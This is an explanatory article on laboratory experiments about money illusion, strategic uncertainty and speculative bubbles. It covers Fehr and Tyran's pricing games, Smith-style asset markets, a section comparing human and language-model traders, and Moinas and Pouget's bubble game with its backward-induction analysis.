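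Comparing the four treatments helps separate the causes of the delay. Over the first five rounds, prices were on average 5.5 too high with nominal tables and human rivals, while the error with real tables and computer rivals was only 0.2. Nominal tables added 0.9 when rivals were computers, because students misread their own payoffs. Human rivals added 1.4 when the tables were real, because people couldn't be sure that the others would adjust at once. The remaining 3.0, more than half of the total, arose only when students had both nominal tables and human rivals. Fehr and Tyran attribute it mainly to students who expected others to mistake high nominal payoffs for high real ones.

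The students' stated forecasts support this. Each student wrote down the average price she expected, and with nominal tables these forecasts stayed high long after the cut. About 80% of the choices in the first ten rounds were exact best replies to the forecasts. In a questionnaire afterwards, 30% agreed strongly or totally that they had believed others would read high nominal payoffs as high real ones, and another 25% agreed weakly. But the forecasts alone don't show that students expected others to make a mistake they had avoided themselves, because a student who misread the table and assumed others would see it as she did would also forecast too high a price.

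Fehr and Tyran also ran 24 groups in which the money supply rose and the equilibrium average price went from 12.5 to 25. Money illusion makes high prices attractive, so it should delay adjustment to a cut more than to a rise. With nominal tables, prices differed significantly from equilibrium for only three rounds after the rise. With real tables, they did so for two rounds, the same as after the cut.

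### Difficulty as a rival explanation

*Does Money Illusion Matter? Comment* (Petersen and Winn, 2014) built on the same design and concluded that most of the initial delay came from the difficulty of the task. It found no evidence that people chose high nominal payoffs over high real ones, though they did use nominal payoffs as a shortcut when several options tied for the highest real payoff. Their earlier paper, *The Role of Money Illusion in Nominal Price Adjustment* (2012), attributed the remaining stickiness to the difficulty of finding one equilibrium among 1,800 payoffs.

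The computer treatment does not rule out this objection. Students with computer rivals had a sheet that reduced their search to 30 combinations, while students with human rivals had to work out where two large tables agreed. Replacing people with programs therefore made the task easier as well as removing uncertainty about others. Some of the 3.0 may come from searching nominal tables without such a sheet.

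Another problem with the payoff tables is that, against the computers, the equilibrium price also gave the highest nominal payoff within reach, 280 for a low-price firm and 200 for a high-price firm. A student who forgot to divide and went for the largest number would have chosen the right price. The treatment could detect slips and confusion, but it was badly suited to detecting the mistake that Fehr and Tyran thought people were attributing to one another, so misreading may have been more common than the 0.9 suggests.

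Fehr and Tyran replied in *Does Money Illusion Matter? Reply* (2014) that both data sets show money illusion affecting expectations, and called Petersen and Winn's interpretation misleading. Their best argument is that prices adjust differently after money cuts than after rises, even though searching 1,800 numbers should be about as hard in both cases. Petersen and Winn had accepted in 2012 that a form of money illusion appears to explain this difference, but considered the effect modest. Noussair and colleagues found the same pattern in a laboratory asset market, where prices adjusted quickly to an inflationary shock but slowly and incompletely to a deflationary one. Money illusion, or the expectation of it, therefore seems to be real, but the size of its effect in the original experiment is uncertain.

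### Complements against substitutes

A later experiment gives better evidence on whether people misread the tables or expected others to. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2007, published in *Econometrica* in 2008), Fehr and Tyran gave nominal tables to 76 students in groups of four and halved the money supply after 15 rounds, which lowered the equilibrium average price from 25 to 12.5. When the average price of the other firms rose by one, a firm's best price rose by one in ten groups, where prices were complements, and fell by one in the other nine, where prices were substitutes. Close to the equilibrium, the best price stayed constant in both versions. Both versions also had the same equilibrium, the same earnings at the equilibrium and the same earnings lost to a forecasting error of a given size.

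| After the cut | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of others' prices, round 1 | 8.0 too high | 0.9 too high |
| Average price, round 1 | 6.6 too high | 1.2 too low |
| Students exactly at their equilibrium price, round 1 | 23% | 67% |
| Students exactly at their equilibrium price, round 3 | 28% | 92% |
| Rounds with the average price significantly off | 8 | 0 |

In the first round, one average price was above the equilibrium and the other was below it. Under substitutes, students who expect others to charge slightly too much should charge slightly too little, and on average they did.

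Fehr and Tyran used this reversal in a set of control groups. Students in these groups began with real tables and, after the cut, played the equilibrium for about ten rounds. The experimenters then restarted the game with the same money supply but gave some groups nominal tables. Under complements, a student who misreads the new table will charge too much, and so will a student who expects others to misread it. Under substitutes, the student who misreads the table still charges too much, but the one who expects others to misread it charges too little.

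Forecasts jumped to 4.6 above the equilibrium under complements and to 2.2 above it under substitutes. Actual prices rose well above the equilibrium under complements and dipped below it under substitutes, as they would if the students expected others to suffer from money illusion. Groups that kept their real tables stayed at the equilibrium, so the restart wasn't the cause. Difficulty finding the equilibrium isn't a very convincing explanation either, since these students had just been playing it, though they still had to recognise the same game in a new table. But the evidence is thin, because only three groups played the substitutes version with new nominal tables, and their dip in prices was not statistically significant.

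### Whether a few people were enough

Camerer and Fehr argue that people who reason well imitate others' errors under complements and offset them under substitutes. If so, a few people who err should affect the outcome far more under complements. Fehr and Tyran's result is in the predicted direction, but their experiment didn't control how many people erred.

Fehr and Tyran simulated groups of four firms in which a fixed number expect the last round's average price to continue and the rest predict everyone correctly. With one backward-looking firm, the group reaches equilibrium in the second round after the cut under substitutes and in the fourth under complements. With three, it does so in the third round under substitutes and the eleventh under complements. If all four are backward-looking, both versions take twelve rounds, because no firm is left to imitate or offset them. So in these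 simulations a single erring firm slows adjustment only modestly, and the difference between substitutes and complements is greatest when most firms err but a minority could still offset their errors.

The real groups with substitutes behaved much like the simulation with one backward-looking firm. The groups with complements best matched a simulation in which all four firms were backward-looking after the first round. About a quarter of the students under complements had chosen the equilibrium price immediately, saw that the others' prices were far above it, and then apparently became as cautious as everyone else. Complements seem to have increased the number of people who erred as well as the effect of each error. After the cut, 49% of the students had rational expectations under substitutes and 26% under complements.

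Fehr and Tyran's explanation is that mistakes cost less under complements, as in the example of the erring tenth, and are also harder to notice. For example, if one low-price firm and both high-price firms expect the old average to persist, the low-price firm's forecast is off by 2 under complements and by 17 under substitutes.

### Tables, collusion and group size

The layout of the tables may explain much of the gap between complements and substitutes. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment on Nominal Price Inertia*, a 2018 preprint, reports experiments in which changing the entries that stood out to participants shrank the gap in initial adjustment by 59%. The rest appeared to arise because fewer prices looked worth considering under substitutes. The strategic setting still matters, but the figures of 6.6 too high and 1.2 too low are not a reliable measure of its effect.

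High prices after a money cut could also result from collusion. In Fehr and Tyran's pilot experiments, which used a more realistic model of competition, students noticed that they could all earn more by keeping prices high, and their attempts to do so badly slowed the adjustment. The main experiments therefore used payoffs that made the equilibrium the best outcome for the whole group, so students could gain nothing by colluding. A student with money illusion might still have tried, because the nominal table made high prices look profitable for everyone. In real markets collusion is often profitable, and Fehr and Tyran expect it to make prices stickier there than in their laboratory.

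However, markets with weaker complementarity should adjust faster, and a best price that moves one for one with the others' average is about as strong a link as a stable equilibrium allows. The effect of group size is harder to judge. Fehr and Tyran point out that a larger group is more likely to include someone with money illusion, but that each member then has less effect on the average. Hanaki and colleagues also found the contrast between complements and substitutes in groups larger than four.

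Prices in all these experiments eventually reached the equilibrium, partly because there was only one. In *Money Illusion and Coordination Failure*, Fehr and Tyran used a pricing game with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. Groups converged on the best one when payoff tables were in real terms, but on a worse one with higher nominal payoffs when the tables were in nominal terms. Students who faced the task individually learned not to be misled by the nominal payoffs, but the effect on groups persisted. Even a student who has lost the illusion does best to charge the worse equilibrium's price as long as she expects the others to charge it.

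## Laboratory asset markets whose true value is stated or easy to calculate

In the pricing experiments, the right price was hard to work out, but in many laboratory asset markets traders can read it off a short table. They can also resell what they buy, so, like Keynes's investors, they may knowingly pay more than it is worth.

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) introduced the standard design. Traders buy and sell shares for 15 periods, or 30 in some sessions. At the end of each period, every share pays the same randomly drawn dividend, and everyone knows the odds. In the version used in *To See is to Believe* (Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan, 2013), the dividend is 0, 8, 28 or 60 with equal probability, so it averages 24. A share is worthless after its last dividend, so its fundamental value in any period is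 24 times the number of dividends still to come.

| Period | Dividends still to come | Fundamental value | Most the share could possibly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 360 | 900 |
| 5 | 11 | 264 | 660 |
| 10 | 6 | 144 | 360 |
| 15 | 1 | 24 | 60 |

Leaving aside any taste for gambling, nobody should pay more than 24 in period 15, because the buyer gets one dividend and cannot resell the share. A trader who sees this should pay at most 48 in period 14, for one dividend and a share that will then sell for 24. Repeating this reasoning back to period 1 gives a maximum price of 360. As in the guessing game, each step requires one more level of belief about other people's good sense. A trader in period 10 who expects a price of 200 in period 11 can sensibly pay up to 224, although the share is worth 144.

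Smith and colleagues ran 22 experiments, and in 14 of them prices rose above fundamental value and then crashed. The researchers blamed "a lack of common, not irrational, expectations". The traders all had the same information about dividends, but none of them knew how the others would use it, a problem called strategic uncertainty. If this explanation is right, a bubble can form even when every trader understands the asset.

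Smith and colleagues also found that prices responded to excess bids, meaning offers to buy minus offers to sell in the previous period. Their regression was consistent with the price falling by one expected dividend per period, as the fundamental value does, when offers to buy and sell balanced, and falling by less or rising when offers to buy exceeded offers to sell. They took excess bids as a sign that traders hoped to resell at a profit, but a trader who overestimated the share's value would have placed the same bids.

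Bubbles shrink when traders repeat the market. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, wrote that only experience shared by the whole group had so far brought trading to fundamental value. Huber and colleagues confirmed the effect of experience in a preregistered replication in 2024, according to the page on *Thar She Blows* in FORRT's atlas of replication studies. Smith and colleagues thought the effect arose because traders learned what to expect from one another, while later researchers suggested that traders learned how the fundamental value falls. Traders could learn both by taking part in a whole market.

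### Overpaying with no chance to resell

If traders overpay only because they hope to resell, a ban on resale should stop them. Lei, Noussair and Plott tested this in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets* (2001) by barring buyers from reselling their shares and sellers from buying them back. Many trades still took place at prices that guaranteed somebody a loss. With the dividends in the table, for example, a buyer who pays 400 in period 10 and has to keep the share will lose at least 40.

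Beliefs about other traders can't explain such a purchase. Lei and colleagues suggested that people bought and sold because they had come to the laboratory to trade and had nothing else to do there. They concluded only that doubts about others' rationality were not the sole cause of bubbles. Smith accepted in 2010 that their result had falsified his original interpretation, though Cheung and colleagues note that he did not fully endorse the idea that the traders were confused.

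The result does not rule out speculation where resale is possible. If some people overpay, a trader who expects them to is right, and she can profit by buying the asset and reselling it to them. Banning resale shows what confused traders do by themselves, but not how much speculators add to the overpricing when resale is allowed.

In *Thar She Bursts*, Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl (2012) looked for the source of the confusion by varying whether the fundamental value fell or stayed constant, and whether cash grew relative to the value of the shares. Mispricing was high when the value fell, and prices were too high overall when cash also grew. Questionnaire responses showed that participants expected the value to stay constant, as people might when they hear the word "stock". When the researchers instead described the asset as "stocks of a depletable gold mine", keeping the dividends and the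 arithmetic the same, mispricing fell significantly.

Baghestanian and Walker, in *Thar She Blows Again*, object that features of this experiment may have anchored traders on the fundamental value, so that they traded at that number without understanding it any better. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2001) found substantial mispricing even in markets where the value was constant, so a falling value can't be the only cause. Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, ran 116 markets with 412 professionals and 502 students. The professionals' markets were also susceptible to bubbles when traders started with a lot of cash or received more during trading.

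### Knowing that the others understand

Cheung and colleagues noticed that earlier attempts to reduce confusion gave each trader less reason to be confused and less reason to expect others to be, because everyone in a market went through the same training and knew that the others had too.

To separate these effects, Cheung and colleagues trained some traders without telling them who else had been trained. Each market had ten traders and fifteen four-minute periods. The training consisted of 30 questions. For every period, working backwards from the last, traders entered the average total dividend they would receive on a share they bought and the amount they would give up on a share they sold. Trading didn't start until everyone in training had answered all the questions correctly.

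Each session had twenty people in two markets of ten. In some sessions, ten of the twenty answered the training questions. They knew that exactly ten people were answering them, but not that these ten would trade together. A trader who assumed that the computer assigned people to markets at random would have expected about four of her nine fellow traders to have answered the questions, but all nine had. The other ten waited, and then learned that nobody in their market had answered any questions.

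| Training in the market | What the traders knew about it | Average mispricing |
|---|---|---|
| None, no waiting | Nobody in the session had any | 37.5% |
| None, but traders waited | Nobody in their market had any | 33.1% |
| Everyone | Half the session had it | 29.9% |
| Everyone | Everyone had it | 18.2% |

Mispricing here is the average absolute difference between price and fundamental value, as a percentage of the average fundamental value (192). It differs by 19.3 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. About 60% of that difference (11.7 points) appears only in the last step, when traders learn that everyone has had the training. Answering the questions accounts for 3.2 points, and waiting accounts for 4.4.

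These shares are rough, because each row has only six markets. The 11.7-point effect of knowing about the others' training is marginally significant (p = 0.063), and p falls to 0.041 if Cheung and colleagues include a seventh market that a server crash cut short. The effect of training alone is not statistically significant, but this may be because mispricing was unusually low in the untrained markets. Kirchler and colleagues found mispricing of 41.4% in their untrained markets. From that baseline, training alone would have reduced mispricing by 11.5 points, nearly the same as the 11.7 points from knowing that others were trained.

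Most of the original mispricing had some other cause. The 11.7 points are about a third of the 37.5% mispricing in the plain markets, and 18.2% remained even when everyone had the training and knew that the others had it too. Some traders may still have been confused, and others may have doubted that people who could answer the questions would trade sensibly.

Prices in this experiment tended to be below fundamental value in the early periods and above it later, and in the untrained markets they were slightly below it on average, so the mispricing wasn't simply a bubble. Knowing that the others had been trained brought prices closer to fundamental value from both above and below, but had no significant effect on average overpricing.

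### One person among five computers

In *It is Not Just Confusion! Strategic Uncertainty in An Experimental Asset Market*, Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2017) used computer traders, much as Fehr and Tyran had in their pricing game. A share paid exactly 12 at the end of each of ten periods and was then worthless, so its fundamental value began at 120 and fell by 12 a period. All participants had a table of these values. Of the 173 students, 72 traded in groups of six people. The other 101 each traded only with five computer traders, which they knew would always offer to buy and sell at fundamental value.

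Akiyama and colleagues compared forecasts between the two kinds of market, because the programs kept prices near fundamental value whatever the human did and comparing prices would have shown little. Before the first trade, each student predicted the price in all ten periods, with a bonus for predictions within 10% of the actual price. A student who understood the market and knew that the other five traders were programs should have copied her forecasts from the table of fundamental values. If she didn't, she was confused, whereas in a market of six people she might also have expected the others to push the price away from fundamental value.

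The median student's forecasts missed the fundamental value by 31.5% of its average when the other five traders were programs, and by 58.3% when they were people. Akiyama and colleagues attribute 31.5 points of the larger error to confusion and the remaining 26.8 to strategic uncertainty, or 54% and 46% of the total. In a post for the LSE's business blog, Hanaki describes bubbles as a mixture of "rational and irrational exuberance".

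The split depended heavily on how students scored on a test of three questions with tempting wrong answers. One question asked the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball (the answer is 5 cents). Among students who answered all three correctly, forecasts missed by 18.3% in markets with the programs and 57.0% in markets with other people, so strategic uncertainty accounts for 68% of their error in the markets with people. Students with lower scores forecast about equally badly in both kinds of market.

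In the all-human markets, the best reasoners made forecasts as far from fundamental value as everyone else's. They were probably less confused than the others, but they expected the others to be confused. Similarly, in the erring-tenth example, people who know the right number account for most of the group's error. Someone who saw only the all-human markets might have concluded that good reasoning makes no difference.

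The instructions told students that the programs traded at the values in the table. This removed uncertainty about the other traders, but it also hinted at the right answer, which is a weakness of the design. Fehr and Tyran's sheet of computer responses had the same problem. However, if the hint had been very helpful, it should also have improved the forecasts of students with low scores, and those forecasts didn't noticeably improve.

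The 46% is also a share of the error in forecasts made before anyone had traded, not a share of a bubble. That part of the error would probably shrink if the confusion went away, since good reasoners doubted the other traders partly because some of them were confused. Training everyone, and telling them that everyone had been trained, should therefore reduce both parts of the error.

### Language models in a market with a constant value

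Researchers have since put language models into a version of the market where a share's fundamental value stays the same. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. At the end of each period, a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and cash earns 5% interest. After the last period, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. The fundamental value is therefore 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout. In the last period, for example, a share brings in an average of 0.7 plus the 14 buyback, the same 14.7 that 14 in cash would grow to with interest.

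A buyer who pays more than 14 needs the price to keep rising. If she pays 20, the next price has to be at least 20.3 for her to do as well as she would have by holding cash. She also has to sell before the end, when the share is redeemed for 14.

People produce large bubbles even in this market. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran 19 markets with 342 people in total. The average price was 31, more than twice the fundamental value, and the highest was 102. Many of them may have been confused, since they had 20 seconds to place their orders each period and needed only one correct answer out of five to pass the comprehension quiz.

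Henning and colleagues then ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model trading over 30 periods in each market. Prices stayed close to 14 in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o markets. Grok-2 produced a modest bubble and crash, and GPT-3.5's prices rose without crashing. Gemini 1.5 Pro sold the share for less than 14 at first, which is hard to explain unless it misunderstood the task. In three further markets, all six models traded together, with four copies of each. Prices stayed near 14 in two of these markets, and the third had a clear bubble, though its peak was lower than the average peak in human markets. Henning and colleagues concluded that the models mostly follow textbook trading strategy and are poor substitutes for human participants.

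In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion with almost the same market. They tested 14 models over 20 periods, again with 20 copies of a single model in each market. The average price across all the models rose above 14 in the early periods and later came back down.

The table shows the typical distance of the price from 14 (the root mean squared error) for people and selected models.

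| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of 19 markets) | 20.7 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | not tested | 0.03 |

(The figure for GPT-3.5 is doubtful. Henning and colleagues also report that its prices averaged 16.5 and never exceeded 20, which implies a typical distance of less than 3.)

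Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from different definitions of a bubble. Ouyang and Sui count any price above 14 as a bubble, while Henning and colleagues compare the size and shape of price movements with those in human markets. Henning and colleagues treat GPT-4o's average price of 14.94 as rational trading, but by Ouyang and Sui's definition its market was in a bubble most of the time. The results are closer than the conclusions, since the median model was a little over 2 from the fundamental value in both studies. Even Llama 3.1, the worst model in either study, was only about half as far off as people were.

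The results also depend on the model. Six of Ouyang and Sui's fourteen models stayed within about 0.6 of the value, while two were off by more than 10. Newer models weren't always better. Llama 3.3 did far better than Llama 3.1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the models in either study is more recent than mid-2025.

Neither explanation accounts for the very different results the two studies got with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Some differences in the instructions would predict the opposite results. Ouyang and Sui called each agent "a rational, profit-maximizing participant" and stated that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times. Henning and colleagues left the agents to work out the value and added that other traders "may not always make optimal decisions", which should encourage speculation. However, they also warned that anyone who paid more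 than 14 near the end might be stuck with the share, and they limited orders to a set range of prices each period. Either the warning or the limits could have restrained a bubble. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

A price near 14 doesn't always show that traders understood the market. The copies of DeepSeek V3 all had portfolios of equal value throughout, to four decimal places. They probably hardly traded, because random dividends would have made portfolios with different numbers of shares differ in value. When nobody trades in this market, the reported price is the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. If twenty copies all bid 13 and asked 15, the reported price would be exactly 14 without any sales.

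Ouyang and Sui also ran markets with 12 copies each of two models. In several pairings, mispricing fell between the levels the two models produced alone, but in some it was as bad as with the more bubble-prone model by itself. Ouyang and Sui suggest that speculative agents can pull rational ones into overvaluation, which would be the complements effect again. A more mechanical explanation may be the ban on short selling, which means selling shares one doesn't own. The twelve rational agents own 48 shares in total and should be willing to sell them all at any price above 14. At 14 each, the shares would cost 672, and the other twelve agents start with 1,200 in cash, enough to buy them all. Once the rational agents have sold out, they can't push the price down, and a bubble can grow without them.

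### Notes about riding the bubble

Each agent in Ouyang and Sui's markets kept written plans and insights from one period to the next. Another model scored these notes from 0 to 1 on twenty possible causes of bubbles. When the price was above 14, the score for expecting to resell to later buyers at a higher price was about 0.21 higher than at other times, the largest difference of the twenty. The score for following price trends was 0.18 higher. Ouyang and Sui conclude that agents often recognised that the asset was overvalued and bought anyway, betting that they could sell before the price fell.

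If this is right, these agents resemble Keynes's investor who pays 35 for a share worth 30. But the scoring model had information on how the price compared with 14 when it scored the notes, so it may have classified ambiguous plans as speculation because there was a bubble. An agent holding an overpriced share also has a good reason to write about selling it, even if it didn't plan to sell when it bought.

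The agents' forecasts suggest a simpler process, trend-following. After a price rise, agents predicted further rises, and those with higher forecasts were more likely to buy. An agent can do this without any view about why others are buying or whether they are mistaken. The models' training data also contains a great deal about bubbles, including descriptions of Smith and colleagues' experiments, so some of the notes may repeat those accounts. Ouyang and Sui accept that they can't settle this, but argue that the bubbles would be equally real either way.

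For each of the twenty causes, Ouyang and Sui then ran some markets in which every agent's prompt encouraged that way of thinking and others in which every prompt discouraged it. They discuss the results as changes in the reasoning scores, but those scores can't exceed 1 and most of the reported numbers are between 14 and 23, so the numbers are almost certainly average prices. The figure was 16.96 without any added instruction.

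| What the instruction was about | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Reselling to later buyers at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Following price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Worrying about when others will sell | 16.79 | 16.94 |
| Following the crowd | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Fearing losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

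Prompts discouraging resale removed about half of the overpricing, and prompts discouraging extrapolation removed about three-quarters. These add up to more than the whole, so they can't be separate shares of it. The discouraging prompts also redirected agents towards fundamentals and risk control, so any of them could have worked by reminding agents that the share was worth 14. The encouraging prompts are weaker evidence about ordinary behaviour, because a model that speculates when told to might not speculate otherwise.

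Instructions about when others would sell, or about following the crowd, had no detectable effect. This is some evidence that the agents weren't thinking hard about one another, although the resale prompts also concern other traders and had a large effect. A cleaner test would put one model among 19 programs that always trade at 14 and tell the model that they do, as Akiyama and colleagues did with their students. If the model still forecast high prices, beliefs about the other traders couldn't be the reason.

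Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require instructions of this kind in commercial trading agents. Every agent in their experiment received the same instruction, but they do not describe a market in which the agents also learned that the others had received it. For Cheung and colleagues' human traders, knowing that the others had been trained appeared to reduce mispricing more than the training itself did.

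## Trading an asset that everyone knows is worthless

Traders in a laboratory asset market may overpay because they miscounted the dividends or are gambling on high ones. Neither explanation is possible if the asset never pays anything. In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2013) told all participants that an asset would pay nothing, then had them trade it. The only reason to buy it was to sell it to someone else, as with the unwanted card in Keynes's game of Old Maid.

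Three players stand in a line in random order, and none of them knows her position. The first can buy the asset at a price of 1, 10, 100 or some higher power of ten. If she buys, she offers it to the second player at ten times what she paid. If he buys, he offers it at ten times what he paid to the third player, who has nobody to sell to. As soon as someone refuses, trading stops and the current owner is left with the asset.

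Each player has 1 euro. If the price is higher, an outside backer puts in the rest and takes a proportional share of the proceeds. A player who buys at 100 euros puts in 1 and her backer puts in 99. If she resells at 1,000, she gets a hundredth of that, or 10 euros. At every price, she therefore has the same choice: keep 1 euro, or buy and end up with 10 if she resells and 0 if she doesn't.

If she cares only about her average winnings, buying pays when her chance of reselling is above one in ten:

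10 × (chance that she isn't last) × (chance that the next player buys) > 1

A player can infer something about her place from the price. The first price is 1 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/8, and so on. A player who sees a price of 1 must be first, and one who sees 10 must be first or second. Both can resell if the next player is willing, so they need only a 10% chance that he is. A player who sees 100 could be first, second or third, depending on whether the first price was 100 (probability 1/8), 10 (1/4) or 1 (1/2). Her chance of being last is therefore 4/7, and it is the same at every higher price if the first price has no upper limit. She should buy if she thinks the next player would do so with a probability above 7/30, or about 23%, though a cautious player would require a higher probability.

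### Why nobody should buy when the price has a cap

If the first price is always 1, the offers are 1, 10 and 100, and each player can tell from the price whether she is first, second or third. The third player refuses because she would lose her 1 euro by buying. The second refuses if he expects the third to refuse, and the first refuses if she expects the second to refuse.

The third player will refuse to buy if she is rational. The second will refuse only if he also believes that the third is rational, and the first only if she also believes that the second believes this. So players can trade even when all three are rational and know that the asset is worthless. If the second player thinks there is a 20% chance that the third will buy by mistake, buying is worth 2 euros to him on average, and he buys. Even if he is sure that the third will refuse, the first player may think there is a 20%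 chance that he is unsure and will buy. She then buys and gets stuck with the asset.

A higher cap makes the chain of reasoning longer. If the first price can be anything up to 10,000, the highest possible offer is a million, and only a player who sees a million knows for certain that she is last. The argument takes six steps to get from her to a player who sees a price of 1. That player is first, her line will see prices of 1, 10 and 100, and all three players can work out that nobody in their line will be offered a million. But the player who sees 100 might be first in a line whose third player sees 10,000, and that player might in turn be first in a line that does reach a million. As at the picnic with the messy faces, everybody knows a fact that isn't common knowledge, and the argument for refusing depends on that difference. Common knowledge of rationality is enough to complete the argument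 for any cap.

Without a cap, nobody is ever certain to be last, so the argument has no starting point. Everyone refusing to buy is still an equilibrium. But if everyone else buys, a player who sees a price of 100 or more has a 3/7 chance of reselling, which is worth 4.3 euros on average, so everyone buying can also be an equilibrium. Moinas and Pouget point out that such a bubble can form with a finite number of trades, whereas earlier theories had assumed it needed an endless series. It still requires prices that could rise without limit.

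### Two results that rule out speculation

According to the Chicago Fed, early theory ruled out overvaluation in various models where all agents are rational. The two best-known results are from 1982.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, start with traders who have already made every trade worth making for ordinary reasons such as insurance, and who then receive private information. They assume that the traders are averse to risk and agree on how to interpret any given piece of news. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to accept a new trade, nobody can expect to gain from it, and traders who are strictly averse to risk will not trade at all. An offer to sell is news to the buyer, who has to consider what the seller knows.

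Jean Tirole's *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* extends this to markets that last for many periods. It assumes a finite number of traders who start with the same beliefs, have no need for insurance, and correctly understand how prices relate to what others know. Speculation only moves money between these traders, so they can't all expect to profit. If they also plan for the whole future instead of one period at a time, the price can't depart from fundamental value. Tirole wrote that speculation "relies on inconsistent plans and is ruled out by rational expectations" (quoted in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, 2012).

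This reasoning depends on a limit on prices, as the bubble game shows. Suppose everyone buys, and each player and her backer count as one investor. The first investor gains 9 times the first price, the second gains 90 times that price, and the third loses 100 times it, so together they always lose an amount equal to the first price. If prices are capped, they therefore can't all expect a profit at every price they might see, but without a cap they can. An investor who buys at 100 has a 3/7 chance of gaining 900 and a 4/7 chance of losing 100, an average gain of about 329, and buying is also profitable on average at every other price. This is possible because each possible first price is ten times as high as the one before but half as likely, which makes the average first price infinite. Real economies contain a finite amount of wealth, which is why Moinas and Pouget treat the capped game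 as the realistic one.

Neither result applies to the participants' own winnings, because the experimenters acted as the backers and absorbed the losses. Three players keep 3 euros in total if they all refuse and get 20 if they all buy. Before learning their prices, they would all do better on average by agreeing to buy. In the capped game, backward induction is the only reason not to.

### How often people bought

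In the experiment Moinas and Pouget describe in their 2012 manuscript, 234 business undergraduates at the University of Toulouse each played once. The cap on the first price was 1 for 60 of them, 100 for 54 and 10,000 for 63, and the other 57 played without a cap. The three players in each group decided simultaneously, so the experimenters recorded what each would do even if someone earlier in the line refused to buy.

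| What the player could infer from the price | Cap on first price | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly last | any cap | 10% |
| Certainly not last | any cap | 77% |
| Certainly not last | 10,000 | 92% |
| Certainly not last | none | 100% |
| Possibly last | 10,000 | 64% |
| Possibly last | none | 54% |

Only 3 of the 29 players who knew they were last bought the asset. Those three were certain to lose a euro, which neither beliefs about other people nor a taste for gambling can explain. Nearly everyone refused the asset when they knew they couldn't resell it, so the other purchases are much harder to attribute to confusion about the asset.

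The two are harder to separate in an ordinary laboratory market. When Lei, Noussair and Plott banned resale, 6 of their 36 traders still made at least one purchase or sale that was bound to lose money, but those traders had a harder task than players in the bubble game and many chances to make a mistake. When resale is allowed, an experimenter doesn't know how many more sales a buyer expects or how likely she thinks they are. The rules of the bubble game fix a player's chance of being last and the number of steps of reasoning she needs to see why she should refuse to buy. Players also play only once, so they have no reason to build a reputation.

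Moinas and Pouget used a regression to separate these two influences. The number of steps is how many tenfold rises separate a player's price from the highest possible price. The next table converts the regression coefficients into buying rates for a risk-neutral player. It leaves out the effects of the price and the size of the cap, which were not statistically significant.

| Steps of reasoning needed | Possibly last | Certainly not last |
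|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 49% | 68% |
| 3 or more, or no cap | 73% | 98% |

Players are more likely to buy the further the price is from the top, even when their chance of being last is held constant. Moinas and Pouget call this a snowball effect. The evidence is strong among players who couldn't be last (p below 0.01) and weaker among those who could (p = 0.07). When the cap was 100 or 10,000, a price of 1 was four or six steps from the top, and everyone who saw it bought, contrary to backward induction.

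Most of these buyers were right to ignore it. About 10% of players bought at the top price, so a player who knew she was second and that the third would see that price could expect 1.03 euros from buying, almost the same as the 1 euro she kept by refusing. One step below the top under the higher caps, she had an even chance of being last, so buying was worth only about 0.52 euros. Further down, buying paid well. Without a cap, a player who saw a price of 100 or more could expect about 2.1 euros, because roughly half of the players at such prices bought. Nearly half still refused, which is reasonable for anyone who prefers a certain 1 euro to about a one-in-five chance of winning 10.

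Participants won 3.35 euros on average, but would have won 1 euro each if everyone had refused to trade. The median player also won 1 euro, so someone who had solved the game and refused to trade would have matched the median but won much less than the average.

Experience had less effect in Moinas and Pouget's experiment than in Smith and colleagues' markets. Speculation continued in groups that played five times with changing partners, and in another session with executive MBA students.

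### Small errors that grow

If hardly anyone buys at the top, it may seem odd that nearly everyone buys a few steps below it. Moinas and Pouget compared several models of how this could happen. In one, called quantal response equilibrium, people choose better options more often but not always, and everyone knows how often the others slip. A player buys with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(Λ × (1 − expected winnings from buying)))

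where Λ measures how sharply people respond to money. At Λ = 0 they toss a coin, and at very high values they never make a mistake.

In the game with prices of 1, 10 and 100, the last player wins nothing by buying, but when Λ is 2 she buys by mistake 12% of the time. The second player's expected winnings from buying are therefore 1.2 euros, slightly more than he gets by refusing, and he buys 60% of the time. That makes buying worth 6 euros to the first player, who almost always buys. The last player's 12% error rate is enough to make buying the first player's best choice.

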